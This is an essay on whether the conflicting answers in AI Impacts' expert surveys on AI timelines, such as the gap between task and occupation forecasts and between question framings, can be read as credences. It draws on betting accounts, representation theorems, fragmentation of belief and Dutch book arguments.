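# Whether incoherent AI timeline answers can be read as credences

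## What AI researchers were asked, and how their answers conflict

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do whatever people can do. People who want such a forecast tend to ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

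Researchers' answers shift by decades when the wording of the question changes. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the averaged forecast of respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than human workers by 2047. AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents to a question about occupations instead, and their averaged forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

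Conflicts like this one are a problem for the philosophy of probability as well as for forecasting. A researcher who answers "50%" may or may not be reporting something she believes, and if no single set of probabilities allows all the answers, it is unclear what anyone can still learn from them. Commentators have read such numbers as noisy reports of underlying beliefs, points within a vaguer range, rankings, expressions of attitude, or no evidence at all. How plausible each reading is depends on exactly how the answers conflict, and working that out takes a little probability theory and a close look at the questions.

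### Credences and curves

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, represented by a number from 0 to 1. Someone certain of rain tomorrow has credence 1 in rain, and someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has credence 0.5. In conversation, people usually express credences as percentages.

A set of credences is coherent when it obeys the axioms of probability. In their simple form, the axioms are that no probability is below 0, that a proposition certain to be true has probability 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A person who gives 70% to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. Philosophers call the thesis that a rational person's credences are coherent "probabilism". Coherence is a weak requirement, since a person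 can meet it and still be wrong about nearly everything.

Most of the argument about timelines turns on one consequence of the axioms. Suppose A entails B, meaning that B is true whenever A is. Then B can come true along with A, or it can come true without A, and never both at once, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

The chance that a stranger lives in France is at least the chance that she lives in Paris. Likewise, an event that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so a coherent person never gives the later date a lower probability than the earlier one.

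F(t) is the probability a person gives to the event having happened by year t. Because this probability is cumulative, its curve can rise or stay flat over time but can't fall. You can use the curve to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. The "50% year" is the year at which the curve reaches 0.5. The curve doesn't have to reach 1. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that machines never match people, their curve levels off at 0.7.

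### Who answered, and what they read

In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of both surveys. It reports response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people who declined held different opinions, and found none that would change the results much. They describe their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

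AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from 2,052 people, and kept 1,580 of them after removing those it had invited by mistake. The article also reports the survey team's warning that researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

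The survey has two questions about human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can outdo human workers at every task on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them.

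Respondents who got the HLMI question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those who got the FAOL question were not told this, but they had just estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, and had then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

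### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts also varied the form of its timing questions. Half of the respondents got the fixed-years framing, in which they gave probabilities for set numbers of years. The FAOL page of the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts 2022), for example, has boxes for the percentage chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they gave the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept the same framing for the whole survey. Either way, a respondent gives three points, each a year paired with a probability.

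Grace and her colleagues turn each person's three points into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, in which the probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ). The shape k and scale θ are adjustable, but two parameters generally cannot match three points exactly. For example, someone might coherently put the 10% mark 10 years away, the 50% mark 20 years away and the 90% mark 50 years away. No gamma distribution matches all three points. One that matches the middle point (k = 3, θ about 7.5 years) implies a probability of 15% at 10 years and 96% at 50. The cumulative probability of every gamma distribution also approaches 1 over time, so the method cannot represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

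Finally, AI Impacts averages the curves by taking the mean of all the individual probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year when this mean curve reaches 0.5, which is not the same as the average of people's own 50% years. If one person is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2130, their mean curve jumps to 0.5 in 2030 and stays there for a century, so a slight change of mind by either person could move the pair's "50% year" by decades.

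Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require several judgment calls. The 2016 wave gives an idea of how much these choices affect the result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that wave, gives median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Counting from 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance is 2116, while the mean curve for the same wave reaches 50% in 2136.

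The 50% years from the mean curves, wave by wave, are these:

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio.hu. Some accounts give the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. AI Impacts first published 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date to 2060.

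The HLMI date has moved earlier each time, by 1, 13 and 5 years. The FAOL date moved 28 years later, then 48 earlier, then 18 earlier. The FAOL date probably swings more partly because its curve is flatter. In 2023 the mean HLMI curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. The mean FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, a rise of about half a point a year. If the whole group became five points more confident, the HLMI date would move by a few years and the FAOL date by a decade or more. The 69-year gap between the two 50% dates therefore looks larger than the corresponding gap in probabilities, although that gap is large too.

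Some other timing results in the survey aren't conflicts. In the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, but two coherent people can disagree by any number of years. Incoherence means that one person's probabilities don't fit together, and a survey can provide evidence about it only by asking comparable people what looks like the same question in different ways.

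### One event, two dates

The clearest conflict in ESPAI is between answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. In 2023, researchers asked for probabilities at fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years ahead, in 2057, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities put it 17 years ahead, in 2040. Fixed-years answers were also systematically later in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which framing is more accurate, and they weight the two equally in the combined forecast.

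The answers conflict directly because both framings ask about the same event, with the same definition of HLMI and the same clause about disruption. They differ only in whether respondents give a number of years for a stated probability or a probability for a stated number of years. A coherent person who gives 17 years for a 50% chance must give a probability of at least 50% for 20 years. Twenty years was one of the horizons that fixed-years respondents usually got, but their mean curve was still below 50% at that point and stayed below it for another 14 years.

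Each respondent saw only one framing, so the comparison is between two random halves of the sample, and no individual contradicted herself. Some of the gap between the halves could come from the curve fitting. If a respondent's real curve does not have the gamma shape, the fit will vary slightly with which three points she supplies, and a respondent who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever happening cannot truthfully name a year by which it will be 90% likely. I would guess that such effects amount to a few years, though one would have to refit the raw data to know. I would be surprised if they doubled the waiting time, and did so in the same direction in every wave.

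### Tasks, occupations and the entailment assumption

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is several times larger than the framing gap, but it is a conflict only under the entailment assumption, that HLMI implies FAOL. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, then machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. The wording of the FAOL question supports the assumption, since AI Impacts uses "the task" there to mean a whole occupation. Grace and colleagues say, a little more cautiously, that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

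Given the assumption, the inequality for entailed propositions applies directly. For any year t,

P(FAOL by t) = P(HLMI by t) + P(FAOL by t and no HLMI by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

So FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its 50% year should be no later than HLMI's. In every wave, it is more than fifty years later.

We can do the arithmetic on a single invented researcher, the worked respondent, who answers 50% for HLMI by 2047 and 20% for FAOL by 2047. Nobody in ESPAI gave this pair of answers. The 50% is the average HLMI answer for 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the 20% is a guess at the average FAOL answer for that year. A straight line between the published FAOL points (10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116) gives about 15% in 2047, and a curve that rises faster at first would give somewhat more.

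If HLMI entails FAOL, her answers are incoherent, because they imply that the probability of FAOL without HLMI is 0.2 − 0.5, or −30%.

### Ways out

Her answers might have an innocent explanation, though. One of several possibilities is that she takes "task" narrowly, to mean a well-specified piece of work with a clear end, while an occupation also includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with whatever turns up and answering for the result. Then HLMI does not imply FAOL, and her numbers are consistent. Her 50% and 20% do commit her to at least a 30% chance that in 2047 machines will beat people at every narrow task and still be unable to do some job. That view is reasonable, but it would have to be much more extreme to explain the group results, where the 50% dates are 69 years apart.

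There is some evidence that respondents took "every task" to mean less than literally every task. In 2023 the averaged forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years longer than for HLMI. The comparison is loose, since a machine could outdo human workers without solving what they have failed to solve. Grace and colleagues, drawing on their experience of testing the questions, also suggest that people include physical manipulation when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. I find this less convincing. The 39 specific tasks in the survey included folding laundry and wiring a house, so some respondents were reminded that tasks can be physical. And when the FAOL respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the categories they picked most were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences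 (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). People who thought physical manipulation was the main obstacle would presumably not have picked these, apart from healthcare.

The respondent in the worked example may instead be thinking of adoption when she answers about FAOL. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and someone imagining an economy will allow for law, cost, habit and customers who prefer people. Machines could be able to do every task by 2047 without having replaced the workers, so her 50% and 20% would be consistent. But this requires her to follow the feasibility instruction in one question and miss it in the other. If she misses it in both, she is comparing the adoption of machines for all tasks with their adoption for all occupations, and the conflict returns. Grace and colleagues list this explanation as a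 possibility for the survey as a whole, again based on question testing. If it is right, the FAOL dates are not about feasibility.

The third candidate is the disruption clause, and here the arithmetic gives a definite limit. Let N be the proposition that no major disruption to science occurs by 2047. Because only the HLMI question carries the clause, her 50% is a conditional probability, P(HLMI | N), while her 20% for FAOL is unconditional. Splitting the FAOL probability by whether N is true gives

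P(FAOL) = P(FAOL | N)·P(N) + P(FAOL | not N)·P(not N).

The last term cannot be negative, and under the entailment assumption P(FAOL | N) is at least P(HLMI | N). So P(FAOL) ≥ P(HLMI | N)·P(N). With her numbers, this is 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × P(N), so her answers are coherent only if P(N) is 40% or less.

She therefore has to think it at least 60% likely that a war, a pandemic, a collapse or something else on that scale will seriously interrupt human science before 2047. Her probability of no such disruption, P(N), can be as high as 40% only if disruption rules out FAOL entirely. If she leaves a 10% chance of FAOL by 2047 even in a disrupted world, then 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × P(N) + 0.1 × (1 − P(N)), and P(N) can be no higher than 25%. A more ordinary researcher who gives 80% to no disruption would have to put FAOL at 40% or above. The clause would then account for 10 points of the 30-point conflict and leave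 the other 20 unexplained. So it may be part of the explanation for some people, but it is hard to believe that it is the whole explanation for many.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Portfolio.hu reports that the fourth-wave survey team says much the same.

### What different people's answers can show

The respondent in the worked example answers both questions, but no real respondent did. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, shows that AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL. So one could say that the answers are not incoherent, and that one group of people expected early dates and the other expected late ones.

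Random assignment rules out that reply. Suppose every respondent i has a credence h_i in HLMI by 2047 and a credence f_i in FAOL by 2047, although AI Impacts asked her about only one of them. If everyone is coherent and the entailment assumption holds, then f_i ≥ h_i for each person, so the average of f over all respondents is at least the average of h. Because respondents were assigned to the questions at random, the average answer in each group estimates the average credence that all respondents have in that outcome. The FAOL average could therefore be lower than the HLMI average only through sampling error.

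Sampling error is small here. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over n people is at most 0.5/√n. This is at most 1.2 percentage points for the 1,714 people who answered on HLMI, 1.8 for the 774 who answered on FAOL, and about 2.2 for the difference between them. A shortfall of more than five points or so is therefore hard to attribute to chance. If the FAOL average for 2047 was near 20%, the shortfall was about 30 points. Skipped questions can't explain much of it either, since more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

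The averages also set a minimum for how many respondents have h above f. No one's h can exceed their f by more than 1, so an average shortfall of 0.3 means that at least 30% of respondents have h above f. If no one's shortfall is more than 0.5, at least 60% do. The averages don't identify these respondents or show that they are incoherent, because someone who reads "task" narrowly or thinks of adoption can coherently have h above f. The framing gap supports the same kind of inference without the entailment assumption, so it is better evidence that something other than interpretation is involved.

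The disruption clause also constrains a group differently from one person. If n_i is person i's credence in no disruption, coherence requires f_i ≥ h_i × n_i for each respondent. The average f must therefore be at least the average of h_i × n_i, which can differ from the average h times the average n. Suppose half of the researchers are certain of HLMI by 2047 if science continues, but give only a 40% chance that it will. The other half are certain that HLMI won't come by then and expect no disruption. The average for HLMI is 50%, the average for FAOL can be as low as 20%, and the average credence in no disruption is 70%. So the 40% limit holds for the worked respondent but not for the average researcher. Roughly that limit must still hold for the people who expect HLMI soon, and they would have to think disruption likely.

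The order of the questions leaves one gap in the inference. Randomisation makes the two groups alike only before they start. By the time the FAOL respondents reached the general question, they had spent some minutes on surgeons and truck drivers and had looked for the hardest job they could think of. If that changed their minds, the groups held different credences when they answered, and each person could be coherent. It would also mean that a few minutes with some examples can move a researcher's date by decades, or perhaps that she had no settled view beforehand. Asking the same people both general questions, in random order and without the examples, would separate these possibilities.

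## What it takes for a reported number to express a credence

When a researcher answers "50% by 2047", people usually report that she gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, as if her answer and her credence were the same thing. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

- Existence: she has a belief state about whether HLMI will arrive by 2047.
- Precision: that state is definite enough for a single number to describe it, so that 0.5 is right and 0.4 is wrong.
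- Faithfulness: the number she writes down is the number that describes the state.

The main ways of reading the survey answers differ over which premises survive.

| Reading of her "50%" | Existence | Precision | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy report | Yes | Yes | Weakened: the answer is her credence plus an error |
| Point within an imprecise credence | Yes | No: a range describes her better | Weakened: the answer is one value from the range |
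| Ranking | Yes | No: she orders outcomes without numbers | Only for the order |
| Expression of an attitude | Perhaps | Perhaps | No: the number conveys hope, alarm or allegiance |
| No evidence | No: she made the answer up on the spot | – | – |
| Fragmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each question separately |

Fragmentation is consistent with every premise, because two answers conflict only if they also report the same state. A person might have different credences in the same proposition depending on how she approaches it.

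Existence, the claim that the respondent has a credence to report, looks like the safest premise, but whether it is safe depends on what a credence is. If only coherent people can have credences, a respondent with incoherent answers may have none, however good the questionnaire is.

Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, separates the practical problem of finding out someone's degree of belief, for instance by survey, from the problem of what the number stands for. On the second problem, philosophers disagree even about what kind of thing a credence is. Some think it is a judgement that a person makes when she considers the matter. Elliott and others think it is an implicit attitude, which can influence her without her being aware of it. If a credence is a judgement, the number she reports will express it unless she lies or mistypes. If it is an implicit attitude,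 she has to estimate something that she may not be able to inspect.

In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues against treating a credence as a feeling of conviction, which a person could identify by introspection. The probability axioms require credence 1 in every necessary truth, and it is hard to see why a rational person should have the strongest possible feeling about each of them. It is also unclear why a feeling should guide choices in the way that credences do.

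### Credence as a betting price

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s connected credences with betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a proposition A is true and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence x in A, its expected payoff is x × $1 + (1 − x) × $0, or x dollars. If she cares only about expected money, she will buy the ticket for anything up to x dollars and sell it for anything above. The betting account explains the credence by the price, so that having credence x in A consists in having x dollars as one's price for the ticket.

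An incoherent person can have credences on this account. The respondent in the worked example would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on HLMI by 2047, and she would sell a ticket on FAOL by 2047 for anything above 20 cents. The definition allows her to have both prices. The Dutch book theorem is about people like her, who would accept a set of trades at their own prices that is certain to lose them money.

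Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that the account is wrong about what credences are. It combines several claims, each of which has problems.

Someone can have a credence without having a price at which they would bet on it. Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen monk who thinks some things likelier than others but has no preferences at all, so he has credences but would offer no price for any bet. Similarly, a researcher who refuses to bet because they think gambling is wrong can still have a view about HLMI.

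Another claim is that her buying and selling prices are the same. But someone may buy a ticket only below 30 cents and sell it only above 60, so she has no single price. A defender could answer that she has no precise credence either, but then the account doesn't apply to many of the people whose opinions we want to know.

The account also requires the price to depend only on the credence. People bet out of loyalty or bravado, or because they enjoy the risk, and even a cautious bettor may care about more than expected money. In an exercise in Schwarz's textbook, a person who owns only £1, values money logarithmically and has credence 0.5 in rain is offered a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if it rains. The ticket's expected payoff is 50p, but he should refuse it, because his expected utility from buying is ½ log 1.6 + ½ log 0.6, which is slightly below the utility of keeping his pound, log 1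 = 0.

AI timelines make this difficulty worse, because HLMI might change what money is worth. Suppose a researcher has credence 0.5 in HLMI by 2047 and thinks that a dollar will be worth only 0.4 of its present value to her if HLMI has arrived. She will then pay about 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 cents, for the ticket, the same as someone with credence 0.2 who expects money to keep its value. Her bets could therefore be quite misleading about her credence in HLMI. But a change in the value of money could not explain why she priced FAOL lower. Under the entailment assumption, the FAOL ticket pays out in every case where the HLMI ticket does, so she should pay at least as much for it, whatever money is worth in those cases.

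The last claim is that the price and the credence are the same thing. This would not follow even if they always matched. We say that she pays 50 cents because she thinks HLMI is as likely as not. If thinking so were just being ready to pay 50 cents, it could not explain why she pays. Philosophers raised the same objection to behaviourism about pain and other mental states.

### When the bet disturbs the belief

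Another problem remains even for people who like betting and value each extra dollar equally. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that a bet, or just the chance to make one, can affect the proposition being bet on. In an example they take from Hájek, a man is fairly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had money riding on it, he might lie awake trying, so he would not bet at a rate that matches his confidence.

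An offer can interfere without causing anything, because it can carry information. If an employee of a leading AI company offered to sell our researcher a cheap ticket on HLMI by 2047, she might well wonder what he knew. Her betting rate might then match her new credence, but Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that we wanted to measure the earlier one. They also describe a bookie who requires you to agree to the bet before he says which side you must take. His offer gives you no reason to raise or lower your credence, but you would still be foolish to accept at odds that match your credence, since he probably knows something.

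Her willingness to bet on A therefore depends on a more complicated belief, and roughly equals

P(if she were to bet on A, A would be true | she has the opportunity to bet on A).

This equals P(A) when the bet has no expected effect on A and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about A. Eriksson and Rabinowicz defend the formula at greater length in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013).

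Betting rates are an even worse guide to credence when the bet is about one's own actions. Suppose a researcher can pay $500 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if she finishes a paper by Friday. The $500 gain is reason enough to stay up and finish, so she buys it. Had the ticket cost 50 cents and paid $1, she would not have bothered, although the odds are the same. Her betting rate depends on the size of the bet, so no single rate can be her credence. Wolfgang Spohn concluded from a similar argument that people have no credences about the acts they are currently deciding on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the argument, if it works, covers all of a person's future acts, and she surely has some credences about those. Few individual researchers can do much to hasten HLMI, though the head of a large AI laboratory might.

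Richard Jeffrey defended the more modest view that bets measure credences but don't define them. Just as a thermometer works only within a certain range of temperatures, bets may work only for some propositions. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that no class of propositions is safe, because an offer to bet on any proposition can in principle carry information about it. They prefer to define beliefs by their function, as inner states that track the truth and guide action, with betting only one of the many things they influence. They admit that much of this account remains to be worked out.

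A questionnaire has some advantages over a bet, since nobody wins money if HLMI arrives and the survey team has no stake in either side. But Ramsey's worry was about measurement in general. He compared offering a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which alters the field. Asking a question can also alter the credence it is meant to measure. If the example occupations changed FAOL respondents' minds, the respondents may have faithfully reported a credence that the questionnaire had just altered.

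### Preferences, interpretation and primitive credences

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) offers a way to get credences from preferences without assuming anything about money. Savage laid down axioms for a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on how the world turns out, for instance that if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h. His representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. On this account, her credences are the probabilities given by that probability function.

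On this account, a person with incoherent preferences has no credences. Suppose the respondent in the worked example prefers a ticket that pays a prize if HLMI arrives by 2047 to one that pays the same prize if FAOL does. Under the entailment assumption, the second ticket pays whenever the first does, so no probability function and utility function can represent her preference. The theorem therefore does not apply to her, and she has no credences, even about tomorrow's weather. But she might actually choose the FAOL ticket if offered both. In that case she may have coherent credences that her survey answers misreported.

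Lyle Zynda showed that the theorem settles less than it seems to even for people who satisfy the axioms. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), he replaced the probability function p with another function, b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. On this scale a credence of 0.5 becomes 5.5. The new numbers do not obey the probability axioms, since b(A) and b(not A) add up to 11, while certainty is only 10. But suppose a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its b-value, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum of the plain utilities. She gets

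Σ u·b − Σ u = Σ u·(9p + 1) − Σ u = 9 Σ u·p,

which is nine times the expected utility, and she makes exactly the same choices. So her preferences alone cannot show that she has probabilities in her head and not Zynda's numbers. One could say that this is only a change of units, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit. The rule for combining the numbers changes with them, however, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the person follows one rule rather than the other.

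In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg point out that experiments have repeatedly found ordinary people violating the axioms that representation theorems assume. If credences are defined as the numbers such a theorem derives from a person's preferences, hardly anyone has them. If we stipulate that the derived numbers are credences anyway, they may have little to do with what goes on in a person's mind, and it is unclear why anyone should care whether they are coherent.

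David Lewis's approach in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) is less demanding. He asked how the facts about a person's behaviour and circumstances determine what she believes and wants. Roughly, the right assignment of credences and desires is the one that makes the best overall sense of her, given her evidence and what she does. It need not fit perfectly. For the worked respondent, an interpreter might put both HLMI and FAOL at 50% and treat her answer about occupations as a slip, put both at 20% and treat her answer about tasks as the slip, or put both at 35% and let each answer be wrong by 15 points. The interpreter would have to choose between these by looking at the rest of her life, since two survey answers are slight evidence by comparison. On this account an incoherent person does have credences, but in its simplest form they are coherent credences that fit her badly.

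Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a primitive concept. They think we can't define it in simpler terms, but that its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision, which they take to be probabilism, justifies using it. On this view, an incoherent person can still have credences. Coherence is a standard she ought to meet but can fail to meet, which is how probabilists usually talk about it. This seems the most natural view for anyone who wants to describe the survey respondents as incoherent. But it gives no definition connecting a credence to its signs, so we need separate evidence that any particular survey answer reports a credence faithfully.

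### One person, several credences

Lewis also offered an account of how someone can really hold conflicting beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. According to Lewis, his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent. He relied on different fragments in different situations and never on all of them at once, and he drew conclusions within a fragment but not across fragments.

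Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. He answers at once that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't come up with her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. A list of his beliefs doesn't capture this. If the list included "Ogden lives in 23-H", we would expect him to answer both questions, and if it didn't, we would expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person by an access table, in which each row pairs a type of situation with the information the person can use in it.

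Rows can also contradict each other. One of their examples is a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of every line-up but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She is confident both times, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain about the beard. Calling her confused is true but incomplete, because a witness with the opposite pattern would be just as confused.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put a coherent probability function on each row instead of using one incoherent function. On their view, a rational person may miss a difficult entailment but should respect obvious ones, so if A obviously entails B, her credence in B should be at least her credence in A. In a long proof where every step is obvious, this requires q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if nobody could see at a glance that A₁ entails Aₙ. With only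 one function, then, she can't respect all the obvious entailments without respecting the difficult ones too. Elga and Rayo therefore require her to respect an obvious entailment only in situations where she is attending to the sentences involved.

### Fragments in the survey

The two framings of the timing question resemble Jack's two questions, since each gives what the other asks for. A researcher might say "40%" if asked about the next 20 years, and "17 years" if asked when the chance reaches 50%. On the fragmented reading, each answer would truly report what she can bring to mind when asked that question. Unlike Jack, who has no answer to one of his questions, she has two answers that disagree, as the witness does. They might disagree because asking how likely something is within 20 years makes her picture an ordinary future, while asking how long it will take makes her think of the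 speed of recent progress. Nobody has shown that this is the reason.

Suppose a fragmented respondent knows that HLMI entails FAOL and uses this knowledge whether she is thinking about tasks or occupations. When she thinks about tasks, she gives HLMI 50%, so she must give FAOL at least 50%. When she thinks about occupations, she gives FAOL 20%, so she can give HLMI at most 20%. She therefore has two timelines that differ by at least 30 points on both milestones.

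Elga and Rayo's theory allows a milder diagnosis, in which she simply hasn't noticed the entailment because no question made her attend to both definitions. A single probability function could then hold both of her answers. Let a be the probability she gives to both milestones arriving by 2047. HLMI without FAOL gets 0.5 − a, FAOL without HLMI gets 0.2 − a, and neither gets 0.3 + a. In the theory, noticing an entailment works like learning a fact. She rules out HLMI without FAOL and rescales the rest, which add up to 0.5 + a. Her new credences are

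HLMI: a / (0.5 + a), FAOL: 0.2 / (0.5 + a).

Since a lies between 0 and 0.2, her credence in HLMI falls to between 0 and 29%, and her credence in FAOL rises to between 29% and 40%. A moment's thought would make her coherent, but her two original answers don't determine where she would end up. A real person might also respond differently, for instance by deciding that she had been too pessimistic about occupations.

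The obvious objection is that fragments are too easy to posit, since one can always add a row to the table to accommodate two conflicting answers. Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, argues that philosophers' usual talk of fragments does not pick out anything psychological. Elga and Rayo accept that if situations are described too narrowly, the table becomes a list of everything the person happens to do. They want the rows to be detailed enough to capture her rational behaviour and broad enough to be systematic.

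If a surveyed researcher has a separate credence for each framing, she should give much the same answer when asked again with the same framing a month later, and the difference between framings should also show up in her answers to related questions and in her decisions. If her answers vary as much within a framing as between framings, positing separate credences explains nothing, and noise accounts for her answers better.

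Limited access could also be explained by difficulty in processing a representation, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes from fragmented beliefs. A printed phone book contains everything needed to find the name that goes with a number, but the search is slow. Similarly, a researcher might have a single curve in mind and make mistakes when she tries to read a year off it. Her credences would then be coherent and at least one of her answers would misreport them, which brings back the noisy-report reading. Schwarz (2026) makes a related distinction with the example of a chess player who doesn't see that his move allows an easy checkmate. The player has the information he needs but has trouble getting at it. Schwarz finds fragmentation models more promising than models that give credence to impossible situations.

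If fragmentation is the right account, it is hard to say what a respondent's one timeline is. Counting her as confident in HLMI by 2050 if any row of her table gives it a high probability would allow her to be confident both that it will come by then and that it won't. Counting her as confident only if every row agrees would mean that someone who briefly can't recall a fact doesn't believe it. Elga and Rayo reject both rules and suggest describing a person by whichever beliefs best predict her behaviour across situations. A survey that questions each respondent in only one situation can't identify those beliefs.

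The usual uses of a forecast assume that a respondent's beliefs are unified. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, notes that Bayesian epistemology and decision theory rely on this picture, which he rejects. Someone who puts "50% by 2047" into a cost-benefit calculation relies on it too. If respondents are fragmented, averaging does not unify their beliefs. The combined HLMI date of 2047 is then a compromise between belief states that come into play in different situations, and it need not be anyone's forecast in either situation. One could still ask which framing gives more accurate dates, or which is closer to researchers' frame of mind when they choose projects and advise students. The survey answers alone can't settle either question, and neither is about what a respondent really thinks.

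## Dutch books: what a sure loss shows about conflicting answers

Suppose the two answers from the respondent in the worked example report her credences, and she would trade at the matching prices, buying a $1 ticket on HLMI by 2047 for 50 cents and selling one on FAOL for 20 cents. Under the entailment assumption, she would lose money to a bookmaker who made both trades with her, however AI turned out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the argument from such bets the most famous justification for probabilism.

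### The theorem and its converse

In betting, a book is a combination of bets. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. He mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers have since disagreed about what he meant to show. Bruno de Finetti later published the first proof of Ramsey's claim. The name "Dutch book" was in print by 1955, but its origin is unknown.

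By the Dutch book theorem, if a person's prices for tickets that pay $1 when a proposition is true violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens. The proof covers each axiom in turn. If she prices a certain truth at 90 cents, she will sell a ticket for 90 cents and have to pay out $1. If she sets a negative price, she will pay someone to take a ticket from her, and may then owe $1 on it as well. The addition axiom concerns two propositions, A and B, that cannot both be true. A ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what a ticket on A and a ticket on B pay together. If her price for the combined ticket differs from the sum of her prices for the separate ones, a bookmaker can buy whichever side she prices lower and sell her the other. The payoffs cancel, and he keeps the difference in price.

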